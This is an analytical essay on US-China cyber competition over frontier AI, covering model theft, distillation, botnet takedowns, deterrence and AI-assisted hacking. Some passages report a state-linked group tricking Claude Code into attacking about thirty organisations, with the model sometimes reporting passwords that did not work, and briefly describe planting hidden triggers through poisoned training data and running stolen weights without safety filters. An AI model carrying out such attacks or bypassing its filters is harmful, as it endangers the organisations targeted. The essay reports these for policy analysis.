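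The value of d may be higher for the laboratories than for an ordinary company, because thousands of talkative people work there, reporters watch them closely, and American officials like to publicise Chinese theft. In September, three agencies accused six companies of distillation. If the agencies had a case of stolen weights that they were free to discuss, they would surely have led with it. That they did not is only mild evidence against a theft, because such a case would probably be secret.

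### What China would want with a stolen model

China's motive for stealing frontier AI is less obvious than American writers tend to assume. Lohn writes that Chinese companies compete mainly for reach, and that China's government blocks American AI services. The government also promotes domestic chips even when this causes shortages, and it may fear depending on something that Washington could cut off in a crisis.

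A stolen model would not have that drawback, because nobody could switch it off. It might still contain the hidden triggers that Lohn thinks the Chinese government fears. Researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents in a model's training data can be enough to plant a trigger, and a thief who copied the weights could not be sure whether they contained one.

This does not show that China is restrained about theft in general. Lohn recalls the Titan Rain intrusions into American government and defence networks more than twenty years ago, and Operation Aurora, which took secrets from American technology companies in 2009. After Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met in 2015, some people hoped China would stop hacking for commercial gain, but Lohn hears less of that optimism now. Chinese companies have also smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips while their government discouraged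 purchases of legal ones, so the government's attitude to American technology is a poor guide to what Chinese organisations do.

Lohn noted that the hacking skill of restricted models such as Mythos has changed how to assess the risk of theft. Anthropic has since released Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but more filters to block dangerous requests. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

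Lohn identified a second target for theft, the list of thousands of unfixed flaws found by companies using such models. That list could be more useful to a spy agency than the model, since each flaw might give it immediate access to someone's network. The list is also much easier to steal because it is a text file, too small to be stopped by a limit on outgoing terabytes.

The motive to steal any particular model fades as Chinese models improve. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, reported that by September 2026 Anthropic was saying the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos. If so, China would now gain little by stealing Mythos, which dates from that spring, but it would still gain from stealing whatever the laboratories are training next.

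### Which routes depend on hacking strength

| Route | What it yields | Public evidence | Need for skilled hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting or hiring staff | Ideas and know-how | China's recruitment programmes are well documented | None |
| Insider copying documents | Designs, code, plans | Ding's conviction | None |
| Distillation | Some of a model's skills | Joint advisory, companies' own records | Little |
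| Break-in to office systems | Emails, research ideas, lists of flaws | OpenAI breaches, neither attributed to a state | Moderate |
| Break-in to copy weights | The whole model | No confirmed case | High, unless an insider helps |

Every publicly established case of Chinese companies or would-be entrepreneurs taking AI technology involved methods that need few or no hackers. Distillation, for example, requires many accounts, a way to pay for them and engineers who know how to train a model. The public record therefore gives little support to the common argument that China will take American AI because it has the world's largest hacking programme.

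Hacking strength matters most for stealing model weights, the theft that Aschenbrenner, Dean and the Harrises fear most. Even there, the laboratory's own weak security matters at least as much. A competent but unexceptional state team might succeed against a laboratory at SL3. Russia or another capable state could presumably try too, so a laboratory's low security rating is not evidence of anything specific to China.

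The balance between distillation and stealing weights may also change. Distillation is currently cheap. If each exchange cost two cents, for example, 151 million of them would cost about $3 million, while RAND's upper bound for a standard state operation, which might fail, is $10 million. In its August report, Anthropic reasoned that stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive as companies check their customers more strictly and make their models' answers harder to learn from. A laboratory that stopped distillation while its weights remained at SL3 would push China towards weight theft, where its hackers are most useful.

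## Whether American offence can protect American labs or reach Chinese ones

American hackers could help protect an American AI laboratory by disabling the tools Chinese hackers use to steal from it, or by making China afraid to use them. They could also attack Chinese laboratories directly. Most of the public evidence is about the tools, because the Justice Department publishes court documents when it disables them.

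### Taking down the hackers' networks

Since December 2023 the American government has carried out at least four court-authorised operations against systems that Chinese state hackers used. Several involved botnets (networks of hijacked devices).

| System | Date | What officials did | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV botnet | December 2023 | Deleted malware from hundreds of American routers | At least 22 months |
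| Raptor Train | September 2024 | Took over the control servers and disabled the malware | More than four years |
| PlugX | August 2024 to January 2025 | Deleted malware from about 4,258 American computers and networks | The group behind it had been active since at least 2014 |
| QScan and QTRouter | August 2026 | Seized three web domains | The group behind them had been active since 2018 |

These operations damaged the botnets they targeted. The part of the KV botnet that Volt Typhoon used to move data became largely defunct, according to *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*, a report by Lumen's Black Lotus Labs. The hackers behind Raptor Train tried and failed to stop the FBI by flooding its servers with traffic, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*.

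A contractor known as QTFY ran two hacking tools for China's Ministry of State Security and People's Liberation Army. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable systems, and QTRouter disguised the hackers' traffic. *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026) reports that QScan handled more than two million scanning and attack tasks on a single day in 2024. That September, hackers used zero-days in Ivanti software to enter three of the Energy Department's national laboratories. Officials did not name a frontier AI laboratory among the victims, but a group that can enter national laboratories could plausibly enter an AI company's office network.

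Some of the damage was short-lived. The Justice Department acknowledges in *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* that owners of the cleaned KV routers could undo the FBI's fix by restarting them, which left the routers open to reinfection. A sister network called JDY, which looks for targets, grew from about 650 devices in January 2024 to more than 1,500 in 2026. It had consisted of two Cisco router models but now includes devices from several manufacturers.

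Discovery is also slow. The FBI had been investigating QTFY since at least 2019, seven years before the seizure. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) describes a cycle in which the Americans find and disrupt a network, then the Chinese rebuild it and keep hacking.

Such a cycle might do little to protect a laboratory. Suppose hackers use a network for 22 months, lose it, and need three months to build another. They are out of action for 12 per cent of the time. If they would otherwise have made twenty attempts on a laboratory, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, they now make about eighteen. The chance that at least one succeeds falls from 64 to 60 per cent. If the laboratory instead improved its security so that each attempt had a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of the twenty succeeded would be 18 per cent.

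Finding the network sooner would help much more. If the Americans took it down after three months instead of 22, the hackers would be unable to operate half the time and would have a 40 per cent chance of succeeding in at least one of their ten attempts. But this calculation applies only if the hackers have no spare network, and Volt Typhoon had one ready before the FBI acted.

*The infrastructure quartermaster*, from Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, is more hopeful about the August operation and argues that taking down one supplier weakens every hacking group that depends on it. This is a good reason to pursue contractors like QTFY. But QTFY also sent traffic through a commercial service that ordinary Chinese customers use to get around censorship, and a contractor that loses one such subscription can presumably buy another.

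This fits the finding in *The Cyber Gap* that American operations have disrupted campaigns without seriously reducing China's capacity. Ferren and colleagues still want many more court-authorised takedowns. They also want to require large technology companies to share what they know about Chinese hacking, which could help find networks sooner. Takedowns also produce evidence that laboratories can use. After the August seizure, the FBI, the NSA and a Cyber Command unit published technical traces of QTFY's activity, which a laboratory can look for in its own records.

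No takedown would have stopped Linwei Ding from copying Google's documents. The takedowns are also weak evidence of how good American hackers are, because the officials had court orders and worked largely on devices or domains within reach of American law, and French police and a French company led the PlugX operation. Cyber Command's operations inside Chinese hackers' own networks may achieve more, but they are mostly secret.

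### The strategy of March 2026

The White House released a new national cyber strategy on 6 March 2026. Its first pillar, "Shape Adversary Behavior", calls for using "the full suite" of the government's defensive and offensive cyber operations. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) contrasts this with the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, which emphasised mandatory security rules for critical infrastructure and greater liability for companies that make insecure software. Under the new strategy, the government would also give private companies incentives to disrupt hostile networks. In August the administration announced that it would recruit private hackers to target criminals rather than the Chinese state.

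Trump's cyber strategy is only seven pages long. Ferren, a former Biden official, observes in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short* that it discusses cybercrime but does not mention China. The strategy does credit the United States with "capabilities that the rest of the world can only begin to imagine".

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026), each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier government policy. Since 2018, the Pentagon has followed a doctrine called persistent engagement, under which Cyber Command tries to disrupt hackers at the source before they reach American networks. Volt Typhoon kept its access to some American networks through most of that period, and Salt Typhoon's known activity began during it. The doctrine did not prevent these break-ins, though it may have prevented others that are not publicly known.

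### Whether more offence would deter China

Supporters of more offence argue that defence alone gives an attacker no reason to stop. If failed break-ins have almost no consequences for China, it can keep trying until one works. General Rudd told senators in January that strong defences "are not sufficient on their own to deter our adversaries" (The Washington Times, 2026). Chris Inglis, a former national cyber director, agrees that deterrence requires the ability both to withstand attacks and to impose consequences on attackers. Kauffman, in *Former National Cyber Director Chris Inglis*, quotes him comparing the two to a hammer and an anvil.

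Rudd also said China understands that a catastrophic attack on American infrastructure in peacetime would bring an overwhelming response. This may be true, but it does little to protect the laboratories, because stealing model weights does not disable infrastructure and governments usually tolerate espionage to some degree.

Rob Joyce, the NSA's former director of cybersecurity, thinks the United States has not done enough in response to Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. In the Aspen Security Forum panel *Cyber Intelligence* (2025), he said the government had not even expelled Chinese diplomats, one of the most basic responses to spying. His complaint is mainly about resolve, since the government had such tools and chose not to use them.

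But Joyce does not think hacking back would be enough. He distinguishes between making hackers' work harder, taking away their tools, and launching destructive attacks to frighten a government into stopping. He doubts the destructive attacks would work, because China's intrusions made Americans angry and eager to push back rather than afraid. *Testimony by Rob Joyce* (Joyce, 2025) lists offensive operations alongside sanctions, indictments, diplomatic pressure and export controls. This supports a tougher policy towards China more than a strategy that relies on offence.

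Ferren makes four main objections to such a strategy:

- **Access is scarce.** An attack needs a foothold in a particular network and a tool built for the systems there. Ferren thinks that China's traffic filters, strict security laws and growing use of domestic technology make footholds hard to get.
- **China can rebuild.** Like Shah, Ferren expects other contractors to take over from any that the United States exposes.
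- **The stakes are too high for China.** Its leaders consider spying and pre-positioning essential to national security, so the threat of a counterattack is unlikely to change their minds.
- **Peacetime operations use up scarce people.** Cyber Command also has to support the war in Iran and prepare for a possible war with China.

Ferren also criticises the administration for cutting defence while promoting offence. CISA has lost about a third of its staff, the State Department has dismantled its cyber bureau, and the government has withdrawn minimum security requirements for telecommunications companies. It also paused planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon to protect trade talks, which supports Joyce's complaint about resolve.

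Supporters can reasonably reply that disruption is worthwhile if China loses more from it than the United States does, even if China always rebuilds. Uren considers the botnets worth disrupting for this kind of reason, though he expects China to replace them. Scholars who defend persistent engagement also reject deterrence as the measure of success. They think rivals in cyberspace are in constant contact and that a country gains security by keeping the initiative. Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, doubts that this will bring long-term stability, and Harknett (2026), in *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder*, defends the theory.

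The objection about staff cuts is harder to answer, and some advocates of a tougher policy agree with it. Joyce warned Congress in March 2025 that dismissing probationary employees would "destroy a pipeline of top talent" that the NSA needs to find Chinese hackers. The Record's *Federal cyber firings imperil efforts to stop Chinese hacking campaigns* (2025) reports that CISA had by then dismissed at least 130 people. An offence-first strategy could work with fewer defenders only if it prevented enough attacks to make up for the lost staff, and past takedowns give little reason to expect that.

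*Not Out of Control* (Herpig, 2026) finds that China has only once changed how its hackers behave, around the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi, after sustained pressure on the whole relationship between the two countries. That change did not depend on American hacking. The agreement concerned theft for commercial gain, so it is a fairly close precedent for theft from an AI company, but its effect did not last.

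Herpig also argues that China's government could control its contractors if it wanted to. Since 2021 it has taken more than twenty enforcement actions against leading firms for how they won military contracts, but none for how they hacked. If he is right, economic pressure on Beijing could reduce theft, though it would have to outweigh the value of what China steals.

Deterring China from stealing a frontier model would take a great deal of pressure, because the United States can punish only the thefts that it discovers and traces to China. If it catches one theft in five, the harm from each punishment has to be more than five times the value of a stolen model for China to lose, on average, by stealing.

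### What Chinese laboratories have that is worth taking

The United States has less to gain from stealing Chinese models than China has from stealing American ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other leading Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so American companies can download them for free. A leader also does not extend its lead by copying a follower's model, because its own model is already better.

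A Chinese laboratory's ideas could be more valuable. A company with fewer chips has a strong reason to find ways to train models with less computing power, and an American company could apply the same methods to many more chips. DeepSeek has published many of its methods, which again reduces the need to steal them. But Chinese companies could become more secretive as their research approaches the frontier.

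Unreleased Chinese models and training plans would be useful mainly as intelligence. They could reveal whether China was about to catch up, how many chips a project really had, and how much it relied on distillation. This information could improve American policy without changing the lead. A government that believes its lead is six months when it is really one month might slow down at the wrong time, while one that underestimates its lead might rush when it has time to be careful.

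Data centres are the main targets for sabotage. Some Chinese companies use data centres in Malaysia and other countries. These may be easier to reach because China's traffic filters and security laws do not cover them in the same way.

### How well Chinese laboratories protect themselves

Ferren's remarks about scarce access and China's near-bottom ranking for defence in the Belfer index both concern the country as a whole, so they do not establish how secure any particular laboratory is.

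In January 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, had left a database open to anyone on the internet without a password. It contained users' chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. Such a basic mistake suggests that DeepSeek was careless as it grew, but it doesn't show that the servers storing unreleased weights were equally exposed, and the company has had nearly two years to improve.

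The Chinese government has taken some precautions against losing people and ideas. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. This makes it harder for American spies to approach them but does not protect their companies' computers.

Chinese complaints are another source of evidence. The most relevant is the Global Times report on NightEagle, the supposedly American group accused of spying on Chinese AI organisations. DeepSeek also restricted new registrations in January 2025, citing large-scale malicious attacks, which Chinese state media said came from American internet addresses. But an American address is weak evidence of an American attacker, because attackers can use devices in other countries. Chinese hackers control the JDY botnet, for example, and most of its devices are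 in the United States.

If the account of NightEagle is accurate, American hackers have already reached the email of people who work on Chinese AI. None of these incidents shows that they have reached a training cluster or a laboratory's unreleased weights. The incidents are also not enough to rate Chinese laboratories on RAND's scale, so they cannot support a confident claim that those laboratories are easier or harder to enter than American ones.

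### What offensive strength can do for the American lead

Offensive strength does little to protect the American lead from theft. Takedowns have so far interrupted Chinese hackers without stopping them, and attempts at deterrence have not ended their spying. American hackers also cannot delete a stolen model's weights once someone has copied them to a disk with no network connection. At most, they could disrupt the data centres where China runs the model.

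Offence could lengthen the American lead if it reached the systems on which China trains its models. Dean's forecast of a 40 per cent slowdown depends on such access, and Stuxnet is evidence that American hackers can damage even an isolated facility. But the hackers would have to gain access to a training cluster and prepare an attack specifically for it, and they can lose that access if they use it for sabotage. If Chinese staff investigated a failed training run and found the intruder, the United States could lose its best source of information about the project.

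China would also probably respond, since Joyce's observation that cyberattacks make their victims angry presumably applies in Beijing too. Its retaliation might succeed, because outside reviewers put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Suppose American sabotage delays a Chinese project by three months and Chinese retaliation delays the leading American project by four. The American lead would then shrink by a month, and this could happen even if the American hackers were more skilled, because their target was harder to attack.

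## Whether AI models are changing the ranking

Most assessments of American and Chinese hacking strength concern people and the tools they build. If AI does the hacking, the country with the better models might gain an advantage in both offence and defence, and a ranking from 2021 or 2022 would be of little use. The economics blog Noahpinion describes a scenario in which China uses a big lead in AI to break into American banks and erase people's savings. The United States could not hack back, because the stronger model would also protect China's networks. Both this scenario and the one-sided cyberwar in AI 2027 require a large and lasting lead, whereas the evidence from 2026 points to an American lead of months.

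### The American models and China's reaction

Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in April 2026 but considered it too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. SecurityWeek reports that the company gave access only to a few dozen major organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme. The programme was meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a similar model. The NSA was among the early testers and reportedly found several flaws in its own systems, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026). If the report is right, Mythos is useful even to an agency full of expert hackers. The NSA could presumably use it against foreign networks too, but would be unlikely to announce that it had.

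OpenAI has a competing model for security work, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In June it outperformed Mythos 5, the successor to Anthropic's April preview, on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. So the American advantage does not depend on a single company.

Chinese companies and officials treat these models as strategic weapons. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in June the security company 360 described Mythos as a capability that China could not do without. OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* relays a warning of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could search Chinese infrastructure for flaws while China had no equivalent tool. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese officials privately shared this fear.

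In September, Chen Yixin, China's Minister of State Security, wrote in the journal of the country's internet regulator that Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He said that some countries could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, and that this put Chinese infrastructure at serious risk. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen also did not mention his own ministry's hackers.

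Chen and 360 both have reasons to exaggerate. 360 was announcing its own answer to Mythos, and Chen, as a spy chief warning of a foreign threat, may want money or powers, as Wray did. Still, their statements are decent evidence that well-informed people in China thought the Americans had something valuable, though not that American hackers have used it.

### How close the Chinese models are

The Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released its GLM-5.2 model in June. The security company Semgrep tested how well it found software flaws, and SecureWorld's *Alert* gives its F1 score as about 39 per cent, against 32 to 37 per cent for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The F1 score combines precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, with recall, the share of real flaws that the model reports:

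F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that found half of the real flaws, and whose reports were right 32 per cent of the time, would score 39 per cent. A model can therefore get the top score on this test and still produce many false alarms. The test also compared GLM-5.2 with a tool that anyone could buy, so it does not show that GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos. Security researchers cited in OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* thought GLM-5.2 could match the latest American models at finding bugs but not at other tasks.

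Zhipu compared its next model, GLM-5.3, directly with Mythos 5. Noahpinion reproduces the results.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws and confirming that they are real | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

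GLM-5.3, the Chinese model, matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was clearly behind at exploiting them. It also slowed down more, finishing another 25 tasks between the second hour and the sixth, while Mythos 5 finished another 66. Kimi K3 had shown a similar weakness in the British and American governments' tests in July. Headlines about parity are therefore more accurate for defence than for offence, because a defender mostly needs to find and fix the flaw, while an attacker needs a working exploit.

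Several people have estimated the gap in months. Lohn told Congress's China commission in April that Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind, and were probably behind at finding and exploiting flaws, though not by much. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the overall American lead at six to nine months. Amodei suggested in the spring that Chinese developers could match Mythos within six to twelve months. GLM-5.3 reached Mythos's level on CyberGym about four months after the preview, but did not reach it on ExploitBench.

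Noahpinion objects that release dates understate the lead. Anthropic finished training Mythos in January, seven months before GLM-5.3 came out, and has better models that it has not released. But this compares the end of Mythos's training with GLM-5.3's release. Zhipu must have finished training GLM-5.3 before releasing it, so the gap between the two training dates is smaller. China could have unreleased models too, and Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise. Because China is short of advanced chips, a secret Chinese model far ahead of the public ones seems unlikely, but one a few months ahead would be ordinary.

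### The suggestion that China had such a system first

Shah's article for CSIS mentions suggestions that China had a system like Mythos years before the United States did. It is unclear who first suggested this or which system they meant. Two known Chinese projects could be the basis for the claim, but neither supports it well.

China has held a series of contests called the Robot Hacking Games, in which programs find, repair and exploit flaws without human help. *Robot Hacking Games*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how a team from the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology won the first contest in 2017. By 2019 the military was running its own contests. This is good evidence of an early and serious interest, and the contests gave the military a way to spot talent. But the Pentagon's research agency had held a similar contest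 in 2016. The programs in that contest searched simplified software written for the occasion, which is much easier than finding flaws in a modern browser.

The other project is 360's system of cooperating AI agents, which the company says helped find nearly 1,000 flaws. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, told Insurance Journal (2026) that some of 360's claims might be overstated but that the underlying ability was maturing. 360 made the claims in the weeks around Mythos's unveiling, not years before it. Two months later, the company was still warning about what would happen if China had no answer to Mythos, which would be an odd warning if China had had an answer for years. A secret military system could exist without 360's knowledge, but the suggestion that one does should carry almost no weight until someone names the system or shows what it found.

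China also had a large supply of software flaws to exploit before AI could find them. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* concludes that China's reporting laws, contests and contractors probably maintain one of the world's largest reserves of these flaws. AI could reduce the value of this reserve. If Mythos finds a flaw that Chinese hackers have been saving and the software's maker fixes it, the hackers lose it without anyone else knowing they had it. The NSA would lose some of its own reserve in the same way.

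### What Chinese hackers have done with AI

Anthropic disclosed the first well-documented case in November 2025. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked Claude Code into attacking about thirty organisations worldwide. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. The attribution comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and could see the hackers' instructions, but outsiders cannot check those instructions.

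Lohn considered the methods unsophisticated, but thought that an AI's ability to keep trying could defeat a common way of defending networks. Companies put several imperfect barriers in front of anything valuable and expect the combination to hold. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of passing each of four barriers. An attacker who has to pass all four in one go will succeed once in 10,000 attempts, but one who can retry each barrier without losing progress needs about ten attempts per barrier, or 40 in all. To prevent this, the defender has to notice the failed attempts and remove the intruder, forcing the attacker to start again.

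Later campaigns were larger or more independent. In July 2026, up to eight AI agents spent four days attacking Taiwan's government. Lee reports that they compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli company that described the attack could not tell which model the agents used. Suspicion fell on hackers linked to China, but Taiwan's digital ministry did not name a culprit. The Taiwanese company TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for some of the work.

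On 4 December 2026 The New York Times reported that American officials believed hackers tied to China were probably behind several recent break-ins at government agencies. The hackers used Artex, a program for testing one's own defences that a Chinese engineer had published that summer. Artex directs a team of AI agents, but the user has to connect an AI model to it. The engineer withdrew it in October, after copies had spread.

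According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), officials were quite confident that China-linked hackers had entered an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information. Some officials and experts thought such hackers had probably also breached the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country consult.

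The use of Artex is weak evidence against China. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals also use it, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. The security company SpyCloud examined a server that the hackers seem to have rented, which may provide better evidence. Beijing routinely denies such accusations.

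The effects are also uncertain. The attack on the Agriculture Department interrupted systems it uses to pay farmers. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) calls the CIA and FBI networks sensitive, but the system the CIA used was unclassified. The New York Times could not establish how significant any of the breaches was. Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, reports that the officials think AI probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession.

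Joe Lin of Twenty Technologies said that users of these fast tools are "trading off on stealth" and on depth. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) likewise describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy, although some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours, before defenders could organise a response. Such tools suit a quick theft much better than the years-long access that Volt Typhoon kept. A noisy tool might get into an AI laboratory's neglected supplier portal, but it would be a poor way to move terabytes of weights out of a closely watched cluster.

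In April Lohn called the danger from Chinese use of AI "more hypothetical than realized". The Artex attacks have since made that judgement out of date on the scale of attacks, though not yet on their sophistication. They do not show that China has the better models, since an attacker evidently does not need the best model to break into a badly maintained system. Artex typically bombards its targets with attacks on known, unpatched flaws, and the FBI found that its users mostly chose cheap Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family.

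### Why a lead in models need not become a lead in security

Better AI models can find software flaws faster and help write the patches. Lohn argues that the slow part is installing those patches on systems that owners cannot easily restart or that a faulty update might crash. Some maintainers have also stopped paying outsiders for bug reports because they cannot keep up with the volume.

Publishing a patch also reveals the flaw to attackers. They can compare the old and new versions of the software to find it, then attack anyone who has not yet updated. Suppose users install a patch at an even rate over 60 days. If attackers need 30 days to build an attack, half of the users are still exposed when it is ready. If AI cuts that to one day, 98 per cent are still exposed. An American lead in finding flaws could therefore give China new ways to attack American networks, even if everyone involved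 was trying to help the defenders.

Restricting the models gives defenders a head start, but it protects only those who finish their repairs before the Chinese models catch up. The Chinese models took about four months to catch up at finding flaws. People who find flaws usually give the maker 90 days before publishing them, which would use up most of that time before many customers had received a patch. Lohn supports early access for defenders. He suggests making the notice period depend on how many flaws the maker has to fix at once, and having whoever finds the flaws do more of the patch testing. However, one security researcher told Axios that defenders denied the best American models might be less able to anticipate what attackers would do with improved Chinese ones.

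There are good arguments on both sides about whether AI will favour attack in general. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that the best models are expensive to run. For example, if a thorough AI search for vulnerabilities cost $1,000 per system, a defender would spend $10 million to check 10,000 systems, while an attacker could try the hundred most promising ones for $100,000. But defenders can share results, so one search of a widely used program can protect everyone who installs the patch. They also have access to their own code and settings, which attackers often lack.

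AI could make model weights harder to steal while leaving the average American network as exposed as before. An AI laboratory can use its best model to defend the few servers that hold its weights, and it can patch them the same day that a flaw is found. A small waterworks cannot do this, even if the best model in the world is American.

China's rules could keep it from benefiting fully from AI that is better at finding flaws. ChinaTalk's *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?* argues that when customers everywhere can find flaws, they will trust manufacturers that are open about repairing them. China discourages that openness, so the reporting rule that supplies its hackers with flaws may also weaken Chinese products.

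Rivals can also use American models. The 2025 campaign ran on Claude, and Artex works with both Claude and OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports the use of Claude in work on weapons. In September Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. Martin reports that two of the group's members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Distillation can transfer some of the same skill to rivals' own models more permanently.

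An American company can watch hackers who use its models and cut them off. As Chinese models improve, hackers will have less reason to accept that risk. Lee points out that the makers of Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products, and anyone can run an open model on private machines. If hackers switch to Chinese models, Western governments could lose a source of evidence even if American models stay ahead.

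Automation may also matter less to the country that already has more hackers. If AI takes over 90 per cent of the work in an operation, each person can run ten operations in the time one used to take. If China has 10,000 hackers and the United States has 1,000, and both automate to this degree, both can do ten times as much and China's advantage is still ten to one.

The result is different if agents need no supervision, because computing power then sets the limit. Suppose American chips could run the equivalent of 60,000 extra hackers and Chinese chips 10,000, close to the six-to-one ratio in RAND's estimate of total computing capacity. The United States would then have the equivalent of 61,000 hackers and China 20,000. But neither country would use all its chips for hacking, and agents running models that need little computing power would use few of them. Both countries might run out of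 worthwhile targets, or of people to judge what the agents had stolen, long before they ran out of chips.

Between these extremes, the United States probably has more to gain from automation, since Rudd says his force is too small and China seems to have people to spare. Just Security illustrates how such a shortage limits operations with the example of Russian hacking, which became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as the hackers used up their prepared resources. In its March 2026 strategy, the White House promises to adopt AI agents for defence and disruption. However, agents would not shorten the approval process that Harding blames for holding back American operations, and officials may be even slower to approve an attack that no human is steering.
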